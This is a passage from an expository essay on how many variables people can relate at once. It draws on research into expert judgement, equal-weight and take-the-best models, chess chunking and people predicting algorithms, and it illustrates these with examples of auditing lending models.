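| A phone battery lasts longer on video calls than on audio calls | 58% | 32% |
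| A burger with fries has fewer calories than the burger alone | 54% | 24% |
| A child gets shorter (six bars) | 46% | 13% |
| A child gets shorter (four bars) | 44% | 0% |

The researchers recruited 180 US adults online for the first three comparisons, then excluded those who claimed to have seen a pattern that wasn't there. The fourth comparison was a follow-up with only 40 people, so its 0% result is less reliable.

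The improbable patterns were easy to understand, and most people noticed them when the layout put the two relevant bars side by side. When the layout separated them, about half the participants seem never to have compared them. Boger and Franconeri connect this to a model of vision in which people can judge only one relationship at a time, between two objects or two groups. Reading a graph would then be a slow series of comparisons, and the layout would influence which ones people make first.

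The experiment doesn't prove that people can relate only two things at once. The instructions asked for at least two patterns, so some people may have stopped once they had two, and others might have found more if they had looked longer. The experiment also measured which relations people noticed, while Halford's measured how complex a relation people could work out when a question pointed them to it. Noticing may be the more relevant ability for someone checking a loan model, because nobody tells them in advance which comparison will reveal the fault. Even with only four numbers to look at, half the people can miss a strange result.

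### Disputes about how to count

Several psychologists published criticisms of the 1998 paper, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips answered them in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. According to the reply, most critics accepted relational complexity as a measure but disagreed about how to apply it.

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, agreed, based on his own experiments, that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of how demanding a task is. But he argued that two tasks with the same formal structure must have the same relational complexity. This would be a problem for the theory, because such tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. One example is the puzzle "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 and x is tomorrow, the puzzle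 becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so x = 4, or Wednesday. The equation is much easier to solve than the puzzle in words. Halford and his co-authors replied that complexity depends on the steps a person actually takes. Anyone who has learned algebra can solve the equation in small steps, but to find such steps for the puzzle they must first understand how all its parts fit together.

Chalmers and McGonigle argued that, under this theory, putting eight items in order would require relating eight variables at once. The theory's proponents replied that a person can add one item at a time to a growing list, so they never have to relate more than three items at once. The same reasoning applies to adding up a long scorecard.

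Juan Pascual-Leone's estimates of memory capacity are higher partly because he counts differently, and he also counted more variables in a relation. He argued that a proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 has six variables, the four numbers and the two ratios. The reply to him was that the ratios count only if the person works them out. Someone who does so replaces one relation among four variables with two relations among three variables each, and then compares the ratios.

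Pascual-Leone's more serious objection was that chunking and splitting a task into steps become "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". If someone succeeds at a task that seems to involve six variables, a defender of the theory can always claim that the person combined some of them or dealt with a few at a time. Halford and his colleagues replied that researchers should establish how people do a task before counting its variables, and that variables which interact can't be dealt with separately. They could also point to a prediction made in advance. In 1993, Halford predicted that children of two and three could judge a balance scale by comparing either the weights on each side or their distances from the centre, but could not take account of both. Earlier research had found no sign that children under about five could use either rule. A 1995 study confirmed that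 two- and three-year-olds could. This supports the method of counting variables, but provides little evidence about whether the adult limit is four.

The reply answers the objection for tasks that psychologists have studied closely, but nobody has studied most lending rules that way. We therefore can't tell how hard a rule will be for a particular reader from its number of variables, or even from the order of its interactions. A reader who tries to see the whole four-way loan table at once is probably beyond the limit, but one who writes down each result can reach the same answer with seven subtractions, none of which relates more than three numbers.

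## What do people do when a decision has more variables than they can hold?

Loan officers usually read an application and reach a judgement without writing out the arithmetic, even when the file has far more variables than the three or four that people can relate in one step. Research on expert judgement suggests that they rely mainly on a few of those variables and give the rest little weight. In this research, a "judge" is anyone who rates cases, such as a doctor, stockbroker or lender.

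### Recovering a judge's weights

Policy capturing is a way to work out how someone decides without asking them. Suppose a loan officer rates 200 applications, all with the same ten variables. A regression then finds the weights that come closest to reproducing her ratings:

$$\text{predicted rating} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{10}x_{10}$$

If researchers first put the variables on a common scale, the size of each weight shows how much that variable moves a person's ratings. A weight too small to tell apart from chance suggests that the person ignored it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who wanted to know what was on a corn judge's mind.

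In the early studies that Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, three variables usually accounted for more than 80% of the variation that a regression could reproduce in a judge's ratings, and the most important variable alone usually accounted for more than 40%. Experts don't necessarily use more variables than beginners do. Shanteau (1992), in *How much information does an expert use?*, argued that experts stand out by knowing which information is relevant.

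These counts can be too low, because regression struggles to separate variables that rise and fall together. Ruth Phelps and Shanteau showed this in 1978 with livestock judges who rated pigs. The judges used most of 11 characteristics when written descriptions varied them independently, but the analysis detected only about three when the judges saw photographs. Good features tend to come together in real pigs, so a judge may look at six of them while the regression detects two. Using most of the 11 doesn't conflict with the limit on relating variables, since a judge can adjust a rating for one characteristic at a time.

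A good fit also doesn't prove that the judge used a weighted sum. In an experiment that Dawes describes, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The correct value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for the three properties, so every term was an interaction between two of them. Yet a weighted sum of the three properties had a correlation of 0.97 with the correct values, where 1 would be a perfect match. A researcher could easily mistake a judge who used the true formula for one who used the sum.

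A study must be designed to detect interactions between factors. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) used such a design with two stockbrokers, who rated the growth prospects of stocks from 11 factors. He found that both relied substantially on interactions. Interactions can therefore make human experts hard to describe, as they do some algorithms.

### How well people know their own weights

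Once researchers have recovered a judge's weights, they can compare them with the judge's own account. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts, describes a study in which stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities, then explained their method in enough detail for someone else to apply it. The regression described their decisions more accurately than their explanations did. According to the chapter, at least eight studies in different fields had made this comparison, and the mathematical model was more accurate in every one. Experts tended to overstate the importance of minor variables and understate their reliance on a few major ones.

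One possible explanation, which the chapter quotes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, is that people remember having attended to each of many factors at some time, but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once. According to *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019), people also seem to judge other people, products and political candidates on much less information than they expect to use.

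More recent evidence suggests that people know how they weigh attributes better than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran three studies of about 300 people each. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A sample of decision scientists had predicted lower accuracy.

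About half the participants in the studies of homes had an easy task, because they had used a single attribute and only had to name it. When the researchers left out everyone who had used only one attribute, the correlations fell only slightly, to between 0.52 and 0.82. People were less reliable at describing how they had combined the attributes, and only between a third and a half described their method fully correctly.

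Morris and colleagues also reasonably criticize researchers in the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. In Morris and colleagues' own study, only 40% of participants did. If a researcher fits the wrong kind of model to someone's choices, that person's accurate report of how they chose can look mistaken.

These findings apply to people stating their own preferences immediately after 100 similar choices. A loan officer predicts who will repay, and she makes her decisions over months, with many interruptions. Her account of how she weighs each factor may be quite accurate, but an auditor would have to check it against her decisions.

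### Forty facts about a horse

If experts rely on a few variables, giving them many more should not improve their accuracy much. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) describes a test of this with eight experienced handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. Each chose the five variables he would most want to see from the 88 on a typical record of past performance, and then the best 10, 20 and 40. The variables included the weight the horse would carry, the jockey's record and the days since the horse's last race.

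The handicappers then received real data for 40 past races, with the horses' identities removed. They ranked the top five horses in every race four times, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, and stated their confidence each time.

On average, the eight handicappers were no more accurate with 40 variables than with five. Three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. The CIA chapter notes that their confidence matched their accuracy well with five variables, so the extra information made them overconfident. With more information, they also became less consistent, changing their rankings more when they judged a race a second time, according to passages from the talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020).

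Eight people is a tiny sample, and the design may exaggerate the rise in confidence. Each handicapper saw the same race again with more data, so he may have grown more confident partly because the race had become familiar. He had also ranked the extra variables as less useful. The result shows only that these experts couldn't use variables 6 to 40 to make better predictions, and those variables may still have contained useful information.

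In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file in four instalments and asked the same 25 questions about the patient's personality after each one. The psychologists' confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly changed. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008), Tsai, Klayman and Hastie reported three more studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. They suggest that people don't allow for the mental limits that stop them from using additional information well.

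### Formulas against experts

A formula can easily combine 40 variables. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the same kind of information. He found that the formulas generally did better.

Dawes wrote 25 years later that he could find no study in which experts had beaten formulas when both used the same variables. That claim was too strong, at least as a guide to later results. When William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 comparisons in 2000, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of them, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper than an expert.

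Statisticians had fitted the weights in Meehl's formulas to past cases. Dawes claimed, more surprisingly, that the weights hardly matter. He compared human judges with several formulas on the same tasks. The numbers below are correlations between the predictions and what happened.

| Task | Human judges | Regression model of each judge | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
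|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, from 10 variables (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, from 10 variables (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students, from 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. In the first row, only five of the 29 clinical psychologists did better than equal weights. The last row is the weakest evidence, because the judges' figure of 0.19 comes from just 23 students. The committee had also admitted all of them, so its ratings had less room to vary.

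Policy capturing produced a regression model of each judge, and the model predicted outcomes better than the judge did. A judge may rate the same file differently when tired or after reading an unusually good application, but the model applies the same weights every time. This advantage didn't depend on the judges' particular weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against. On average, these predicted outcomes about as well as the models of the judges.

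The experts contributed the choice of variables and the direction of each one's effect. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is "to know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features predicted survival.

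### Why equal weights lose so little

Suppose the best weighted sum for predicting repayment gives an applicant's payment record twice the weight of card use. The invented scores below are in standard deviations from the average, and higher scores are safer.

| Applicant | Payment record | Card use | Best weights (2 and 1) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
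| C | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.5 |
| E | +1.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Both formulas put the first four applicants in the same order. They differ only in where they place E, who has an excellent payment record but very heavy card use. The best weights place E above C, and equal weights place E below it. When two variables are positively correlated, people who score high on one usually score high on the other, so there are few applicants like E whom the formulas rank differently.

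If r is the correlation between the two variables, the correlation between the two formulas' scores is

$$\frac{3(1+r)}{\sqrt{2(1+r)(5+4r)}}$$

The correlation between the two formulas' scores is about 0.95 when r is 0 and about 0.98 when r is 0.5. Multiplying it by the best formula's correlation with repayment gives the equal-weight formula's correlation with repayment. For example, if r is 0.5 and the best formula's correlation with repayment is 0.50, the equal-weight formula's is 0.49. If r is −0.8, so that most applicants who are good on one variable are bad on the other, the correlation between the scores falls to about 0.71 and the choice of weights matters a lot.

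Nobody knows the best weights, so a regression has to estimate them from past cases. Dawes says it needs 15 to 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights. The results in his table fit this. The study of student grades had 90 students and ten variables, or nine students per variable, and equal weights did better. The study of psychosis and neurosis had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 patients per score, and regression did much better.

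Equal weights fail when someone gets the direction of a variable wrong, adds variables unrelated to the outcome, or applies the formula where one variable reverses the direction of another. For example, a large loan might be a good sign in wealthy applicants and a bad sign in poor ones.

### Deciding on one reason

If weights matter so little, we may be able to leave out most of the variables too. In an example Dawes gives from lending, Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities would have classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better than that. Dawes singled out that ratio after the results were known, so its lead may be partly due to hindsight.

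Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein made a general case for ignoring information in 1996. They proposed a rule called take-the-best, for deciding which of two options scores higher on something unknown. Their main example was which of two German cities has more inhabitants, given yes-or-no facts such as whether each has a university or a football team in the top league. The rule works as follows:

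1. If you recognise only one of the two options, choose that one.
2. If you recognise both, look at the most valid cue. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it favours one option.
3. If the cue favours one option, choose that option and stop.
4. If it doesn't, go to the next most valid cue and repeat.
5. If no cue favours either option, guess.

A lender could use steps two to five to decide which of two applicants is more likely to repay:

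| Cue, most valid first | Applicant F | Applicant G |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | Yes | Yes |
| Uses under half the card limit | Yes | No |
| At least four years of credit history | No | Yes |
| Steady income | No | Yes |

The first cue is the same for F and G. The second favours F, so the lender chooses F without looking at the rest. If the lender weighted all the cues equally, they would choose G, who has three good answers to F's two.

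Whether F or G is the better choice depends on the cues' true weights. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, F scores 12 and G scores 11. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, and take-the-best always picks the same option as the full weighted sum. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 2, F scores 7 and G scores 8, so stopping early wrongly picks F.

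In 1999, Gigerenzer, Goldstein and Jean Czerlinski tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets, on topics such as house prices and school dropout rates. On the cases used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, equal weights 69% and regression 68%. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while the other two used all of them, an average of 7.7.

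Regression's accuracy fell further because it had more weights to estimate. With few past cases, the estimated weights partly reflect chance patterns that don't repeat in new data. Statisticians divide the avoidable part of prediction error into bias, which occurs when a method is too simple to fit the facts, and variance, which occurs when it is too sensitive to the particular cases used to fit it. Ignoring cues usually raises bias and lowers variance, so it improves predictions when variance falls by more than bias rises.

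Take-the-best therefore does well when past cases are scarce, when one cue is much more informative than the rest, or when the cues are so closely correlated that later ones would rarely change the answer. It does badly when many independent cues are about equally informative and there is plenty of data. It also loses information when it reduces quantities to yes-or-no cues. For example, a rule based only on whether card use is under half the limit treats 51% and 99% as the same. A lender with millions of past loans has little reason to use take-the-best.

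Critics also point out that the rule is simple only once someone has ranked the cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 83 cities form 3,403 pairs, and computing the validity of nine cues over all of them is too much work for a quick mental shortcut. People might learn a rough order from experience or from colleagues, but the rule doesn't include a method for doing so.

The accuracy of take-the-best doesn't show that people use it. Experiments suggest that people change their strategy with the task, for example when they are short of time or when some attributes matter much more than others. Half of Morris and colleagues' participants chose homes on a single attribute, which is close to take-the-best, but only 15% of the people who chose films did the same.

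### Leaving it to the unconscious

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that conscious thought has too little capacity for complex choices, and that people choose better if they take in the information and then think about something else. In one experiment, participants read either four or 12 facts about each of four imaginary cars, one of which had mostly good features. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. Those who had thought about the cars chose the best one more often when there were four facts per car, but those who had solved anagrams did so more often when there were 12.

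The finding that distraction helps people make complex decisions hasn't held up well. A 2011 meta-analysis by Madelijn Strick, Dijksterhuis and others reported a modest advantage for distraction overall. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a replication with 399 people, under the conditions that supporters of the theory considered most favourable, and found no advantage. In their own meta-analysis, they found that the positive results came from studies with small samples, which are more likely to produce large effects by chance. They concluded that there was no reliable support for the claim.

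The experiment was also an odd test of deliberation because participants had to work from memory with 48 facts, twelve about each of four cars. They may have chosen badly after conscious thought because they had forgotten most of the facts. Someone with the file in front of her wouldn't have that problem.

### A fair comparison for an algorithm

Dawes knew of a Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors. No clinician had ever outperformed the formula. The staff were presumably comparing it with a perfect diagnosis rather than with their own record, which would have contained more errors.

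An auditor learns little about whether a lender should use an algorithm by comparing it with a loan officer who weighs forty variables correctly, because no such officer exists. A more useful comparison is with the people who would otherwise make the decisions. The auditor could give them and the algorithm the same past applications, from borrowers whose later repayments are on record, and include some applications twice to see whether the answers change. The auditor could then use policy capturing to estimate how much weight the people and the algorithm gave to each variable. This test would still leave out anyone the lender had refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

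An algorithm could outperform the loan officers and still be unacceptable. Forty officers have forty somewhat different policies, so an applicant whom one refuses unfairly may succeed with another. If the lender replaces them all with one algorithm, it will repeat any unfair refusal for every similar applicant.

People can also use facts that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, a loan officer should overrule the lender's two-variable rule when it rejects the surgeon with a new credit file. But Meehl also warned that experts think they have found such exceptions too often, and overrule formulas that were right.

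## Can knowledge, diagrams or computers get round the limit?

People who ignore most of the variables in a decision often lose little accuracy. Someone checking a lending model can't rely on this, because the fault may involve a variable they ignored. They can try to handle more variables by learning to group them into chunks, working in written steps, or keeping the facts on a screen. These methods greatly increase the number of facts a person can use, but have much less effect on how many variables the person can relate at once.

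### What chess masters remember

The best-known evidence about expert chunks comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces. The players then rebuilt the position from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

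The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar arrangements of pieces and remembering each one as a unit, rather than from an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon looked for these units, or chunks, by timing the players. In a separate task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers assumed that they took in one chunk at each glance. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, so the researchers treated longer pauses in the memory task as boundaries between chunks. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication, supported the two-second boundary but found substantially larger chunks in masters than Chase and Simon had.

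Chase and Simon's three players were too few to show that scrambling the board removes a master's advantage completely. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in all but Chase and Simon's, the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest. But the advantage was small. A rating difference of 400 points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and a master, meant recalling about one more piece on random boards and five more on real positions. Gobet and Simon suggest that masters know so many patterns that a few turn up by chance even on a scrambled board.

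Familiar structure helps experienced programmers remember code. In a 1976 study, the most experienced programmers recalled about 18 lines of a short program perfectly, but only about six when the lines were in random order. An experienced auditor should therefore find it easier to remember a model with a familiar structure, such as a scorecard. The thousands of weights in a machine-learning model may seem more like the shuffled code.

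Knowledge also affects which facts people notice. Go and gomoku are different games played on the same board with the same stones. In a 1975 experiment, people who had learned both games saw the same position twice, once rotated and with the colours reversed. When they thought it came from go, they remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in go as of those that mattered in gomoku, and when they thought it came from gomoku, the result was reversed. A loan officer who reads a file as a possible fraud may likewise remember different facts from one who reads it as a possible default.

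### The runner who could recall 82 digits

*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes how far practice can increase memory span. The researchers read digits at one per second to a student known as SF, who then repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one shorter if he was wrong. He started with an ordinary span of seven digits and reached 82 after two years and 264 sessions. The researchers then taught his method to a second person, who reached 68.

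SF was a long-distance runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times, so 3526 could become 35 minutes and 26 seconds. This gave him a large stock of chunks for numbers but none for letters. When the researchers switched him to letters after three months of practice, he could recall only about six, so his working memory seems not to have grown.

Race times can't be the whole explanation, because 82 digits in groups of four still make more than 20 groups, far more than working memory can hold. Chase and Ericsson concluded that SF stored the groups in long-term memory and used a memorised framework to keep track of their order. In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended this idea to other kinds of expertise in their theory of long-term working memory. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) explains that experts connect new information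 to things they already know, which gives them cues for finding it again. They later recreate those cues to retrieve the information. With enough practice, this becomes so fast and reliable that long-term memory can do part of the job of working memory.

Chess players remember most of what they know about a position after an interruption that should have erased anything they were holding only by rehearsal. Long, demanding interruptions have a small effect. This suggests that the players store the position in long-term memory, which psychologists had thought too slow and unreliable to use this way. The main rival to long-term working memory theory is template theory, which proposes that masters know large patterns of perhaps 12 pieces, with empty slots for the details that vary. Delaney notes that long-term working memory theory is stated in words and its predictions are sometimes vague, which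 makes the two theories hard to compare.

Under either theory, an experienced loan officer could readily recall far more than four facts about an applicant. But a person can remember facts without being able to reason with them. Delaney describes a woman with no experience of chess who learned, in 50 hours of training, to memorise positions and put the pieces back on the board. This training was no use for playing the game. Similarly, someone who has memorised all twenty variables in a scorecard may have no idea whether the scorecard is any good.

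Chunks can also mislead people. In another study that Delaney cites, chess masters could get stuck on the patterns they recognised first in a position. An auditor who quickly recognises a model as "just another scorecard" could miss what is unusual about it.

### What a chunk hides

Halford and his co-authors identified a more basic drawback of chunking in their 1998 paper. While people treat several variables as one chunk, they can't use the relations between those variables. This may be because, as Chase and Simon thought, working memory holds only a label for each chunk, while its contents stay in long-term memory until the person retrieves them.

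One of Halford's examples was speed, which combines distance and time. A driver can treat speed as a single number and compare it with the speed limit. But that number isn't enough to work out how a half-hour delay would change a trip's average speed. Suppose two trips both averaged 60 km/h. If the first covered 120 km in two hours, the delay would reduce its average to 48 km/h. If the second covered 30 km in half an hour, the delay would reduce its average to 30 km/h. To see why the answers differ, a person has to separate speed into distance and time, and then relate all three variables again.

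"Creditworthiness" works the same way. Under the lender's two-variable rule, an applicant with 30 months of credit history who uses 55% of her card limit gets 85 points. So does an applicant with 18 months of history who uses 15% of his limit (35 + 50). A loan officer can remember both as "not quite creditworthy" and refuse them. But if their card use stays the same, she will reach 100 points in 18 months and he will reach it in six. The officer can't tell them this without going back to the separate variables.

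An auditor has the same problem on a larger scale. To know whether a lender treats people with short credit histories unfairly, she needs to know how credit history affects creditworthiness, and she can't learn that from the word "creditworthiness" alone.

Unpacking a familiar chunk is fast. Chase and Simon cite an estimate of about two seconds to begin on a chunk and 0.3 seconds for each further element. But each element then takes up its own space in working memory, and an expert may not be able to list them all. Chase and Simon thought players recognise patterns too quickly to describe accurately what they are doing.

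### Working in steps

Anyone who multiplies 47 by 36 in their head has to remember 282 (47 × 6) while working out 1,410 (47 × 30), and then add the two. People who practise mental arithmetic for years get better at storing such results. Chase and Ericsson report that expert mental calculators generally have digit spans two or three times as large as normal. Other people can get much the same advantage by writing 282 down, so that they don't have to remember it.

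Written steps work well for an additive rule because a loan officer can write down 60 points for credit history and won't have to change that number when she reads about income or card use.

They also work for sequential procedures. Suppose a lender first refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, then anyone who uses more than 90% of their card limit, and so on through ten questions. At each step, the officer only needs to know which question comes next. This is still true when the next question depends on the last answer, as in a flow chart. A chart that asks every applicant ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endings, but each applicant follows only one path.

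In principle, a person could follow any algorithm one small step at a time, even one full of interactions between variables, because computers also work in small steps. The main obstacle is time. At five seconds each, a billion multiplications would take about 158 years without a break.

Interactions are a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to know how a rule behaves in general. Under the additive rule, an auditor needs only one note on the effect of lower card use. If that effect also depends on three other yes-or-no variables, she needs eight notes, one for each combination. If it depends on ten others, she needs 1,024. She can write them all down, but to see a pattern she has to relate them to each other.

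She could save effort by writing down an average, but averages can hide faults. In the four-way loan rule, newcomers gained 30, 50, 35 or 70 points for cutting heavy card use, depending on their income and the size of the loan. Suppose a programming mistake turns the 70 into −10, so that newcomers with irregular incomes who want large loans lose points for using less credit. The average across the four groups is still a gain of about 26 points, which looks sensible.

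### What a display can do

A screen or a sheet of paper can also hold the facts themselves. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, argues that chat windows are bad for analysing data because earlier results scroll out of sight. He proposes a formula for the number of items that a person needs but can neither see nor remember:

$$O = \max(0,\; m - v - W)$$

Here m is the number of items the person needs, v is the number they can see and W is the capacity of working memory, which Reddy takes to be about four. Suppose an analyst needs eight items. If a chat window shows only the latest one, O = 8 − 1 − 4 = 3, so she will lose track of three. If a side panel keeps four items in view, O falls to zero. Reddy, chief scientist at a software company, chose these numbers as an illustration and presents the formula as a proposal to be tested.

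The formula describes storage reasonably well, but it wrongly implies that nobody is overloaded once everything is visible. Halford's participants could see the graphs and still only guessed at five-way interactions. About half of Boger and Franconeri's participants missed a strange result among four bars when the layout separated the two bars that mattered.

A good layout can make some relations easy to see. The lender could draw a graph with card use along the bottom and points up the side, using one line for newcomers and another for everyone else. If the newcomers' line is steeper, card use matters more for them, and most people could see that quickly. Adding income to the rule requires a second graph, and adding the size of the loan requires four in total. The viewer must then compare the gap between the lines in one graph with the gap in another, and check whether that difference changes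 for large loans. The graphs show all the numbers, but the viewer still has to make this comparison mentally.

With an interactive tool, an auditor can move a slider for card use and watch an applicant's score change. The computer does the arithmetic, but the result applies only to that applicant. To find out whether card use has the same effect for others, she has to try more applicants and compare the results, so it helps if the tool keeps earlier results on the screen.

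A computer can do some of the comparing too. With ten yes-or-no variables, it could check every combination almost instantly and list any in which lower card use reduces the score. That would find the −10 in the faulty loan rule without the auditor having to understand the four-way interaction. But she would first have to think of asking whether lower card use ever reduces the score. An AI tool could suggest questions or summarise the model for her, but then she would need a way to check the tool.

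### Predicting an algorithm without following it

People can sometimes predict what a very complex algorithm will do without following any of its steps. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,250 US adults and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked from highest to lowest by one of the algorithms. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They had at least a minute to study the feed, then answered ten practice questions with feedback. In 30 test questions without feedback, they then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

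The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if the algorithm's concept met three conditions. It had to be *available*, meaning that it comes readily to mind; *compact*, meaning that people can think of it as a single idea, like a chunk; and *aligned*, meaning that the algorithm applies it the same way they do. The table shows five of the algorithms.

| What the algorithm ranks highest | Condition it fails | Correct predictions |
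|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | None | About 80% or more |
| Posts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rates as well written | None | About 80% or more |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns, such as "I" | Available | 60% or less |
| Well-written posts if they have many likes, badly written ones if they don't | Compact | 60% or less |
| Posts with the most likes, but with some posts swapped at random | Aligned | Just over 60% |

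On average, people were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20. Guessing would score 50%. The lowest score among the five was 79.6%, above the highest among the other 20, which was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions gave no significant benefit.

A language model uses billions of numbers to rate a post, and nobody could work through them. But a person who thinks the model favours good writing can read two posts and choose the better written one. If the model's ratings are similar to her own judgements, she will usually be right, even though she reached her answer in a different way. Counting pronouns is a far simpler calculation, but hardly anyone looking at a feed of political posts thinks of it. Many people guessed that likes, replies or views were involved when they weren't.

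Most of the difficulty was in finding the rule. Participants who described the algorithm's rule completely correctly then got 97.5% of their predictions right, while those whose description was completely wrong got 55%. Most people could probably have counted the pronouns if the researchers had told them to. An auditor who has a description of the model therefore has a big advantage over these participants.

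The algorithm that reversed its preference for posts with few likes used a two-way interaction, which people can easily understand when someone points it out. But people who had to discover it from examples did little better than guessing. Popowski and colleagues found that when a simple idea failed in practice, many people added more variables without saying how they combined. One thought the algorithm "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. Because such a description doesn't say how the variables combine, it is almost impossible to disprove and almost useless for making predictions.

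One reason to be cautious about the theory is that the researchers decided for themselves which algorithms met each condition. Another is that in an earlier version of the study, contrary to the theory, people did significantly better than chance with an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views. The researchers found that other ideas that happened to give similar rankings could explain this, and they left that algorithm out of the final study. Their explanation is plausible, but leaving the algorithm out made the final study a somewhat easier test for the theory.

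It is also unclear how well the result applies to lending. People can recognise good writing, but loan officers aren't especially good at recognising who will repay. The decisions of a more accurate model must sometimes differ from theirs, and their own judgement will be a poor guide to those decisions.

### Why good predictions can miss faults

A person can predict an algorithm well with the wrong idea of how it works. In the experiment, ranking posts by retweets gave the same answer as ranking them by likes for every pair of posts, so people who thought the algorithm used retweets were no less accurate. Two people scored almost perfectly on the pronoun algorithm by ranking posts lower if the posts were 15 to 17 days old. In a follow-up to the earlier study, the researchers chose posts for which such coincidences did not hold, and people's accuracy fell. An auditor who relied on a coincidence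 could be right about thousands of ordinary applicants and then wrong about an unusual one.

The test questions were also easier than many real cases, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and one from the bottom eighth. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can predict how an algorithm will rank two similar posts, or which of two borderline applicants a lender will refuse.

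More importantly, someone who predicts an algorithm's output from her own idea of good writing is predicting what it would do if it worked properly. Her predictions will fail exactly where the algorithm is faulty, and she won't find out unless she checks them against its real output. Even then, she may dismiss a few wrong predictions as noise. Popowski and colleagues found that participants often stuck with ideas that were right only about 70% of the time. They also say that detecting errors differs from predicting behaviour and often requires knowing how the algorithm works.

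Suppose the writing-quality model unfairly gives low ratings to well-argued posts in a regional dialect, and these make up 1% of all posts. A person could predict its rating of every other post correctly, score 99% and never suspect a problem. If she checked 30 posts at random, she would have only a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the underrated posts.

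## What happens when people are shown a model with more variables?

People who know what a model is supposed to do can often predict its output and still miss its faults. An obvious remedy is to give them an explanation of how the model works that is short enough to read. Researchers have tested this by giving groups of people the same task with shorter or longer explanations.

### Pricing an apartment with two variables or eight

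Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. The simpler model used two variables:

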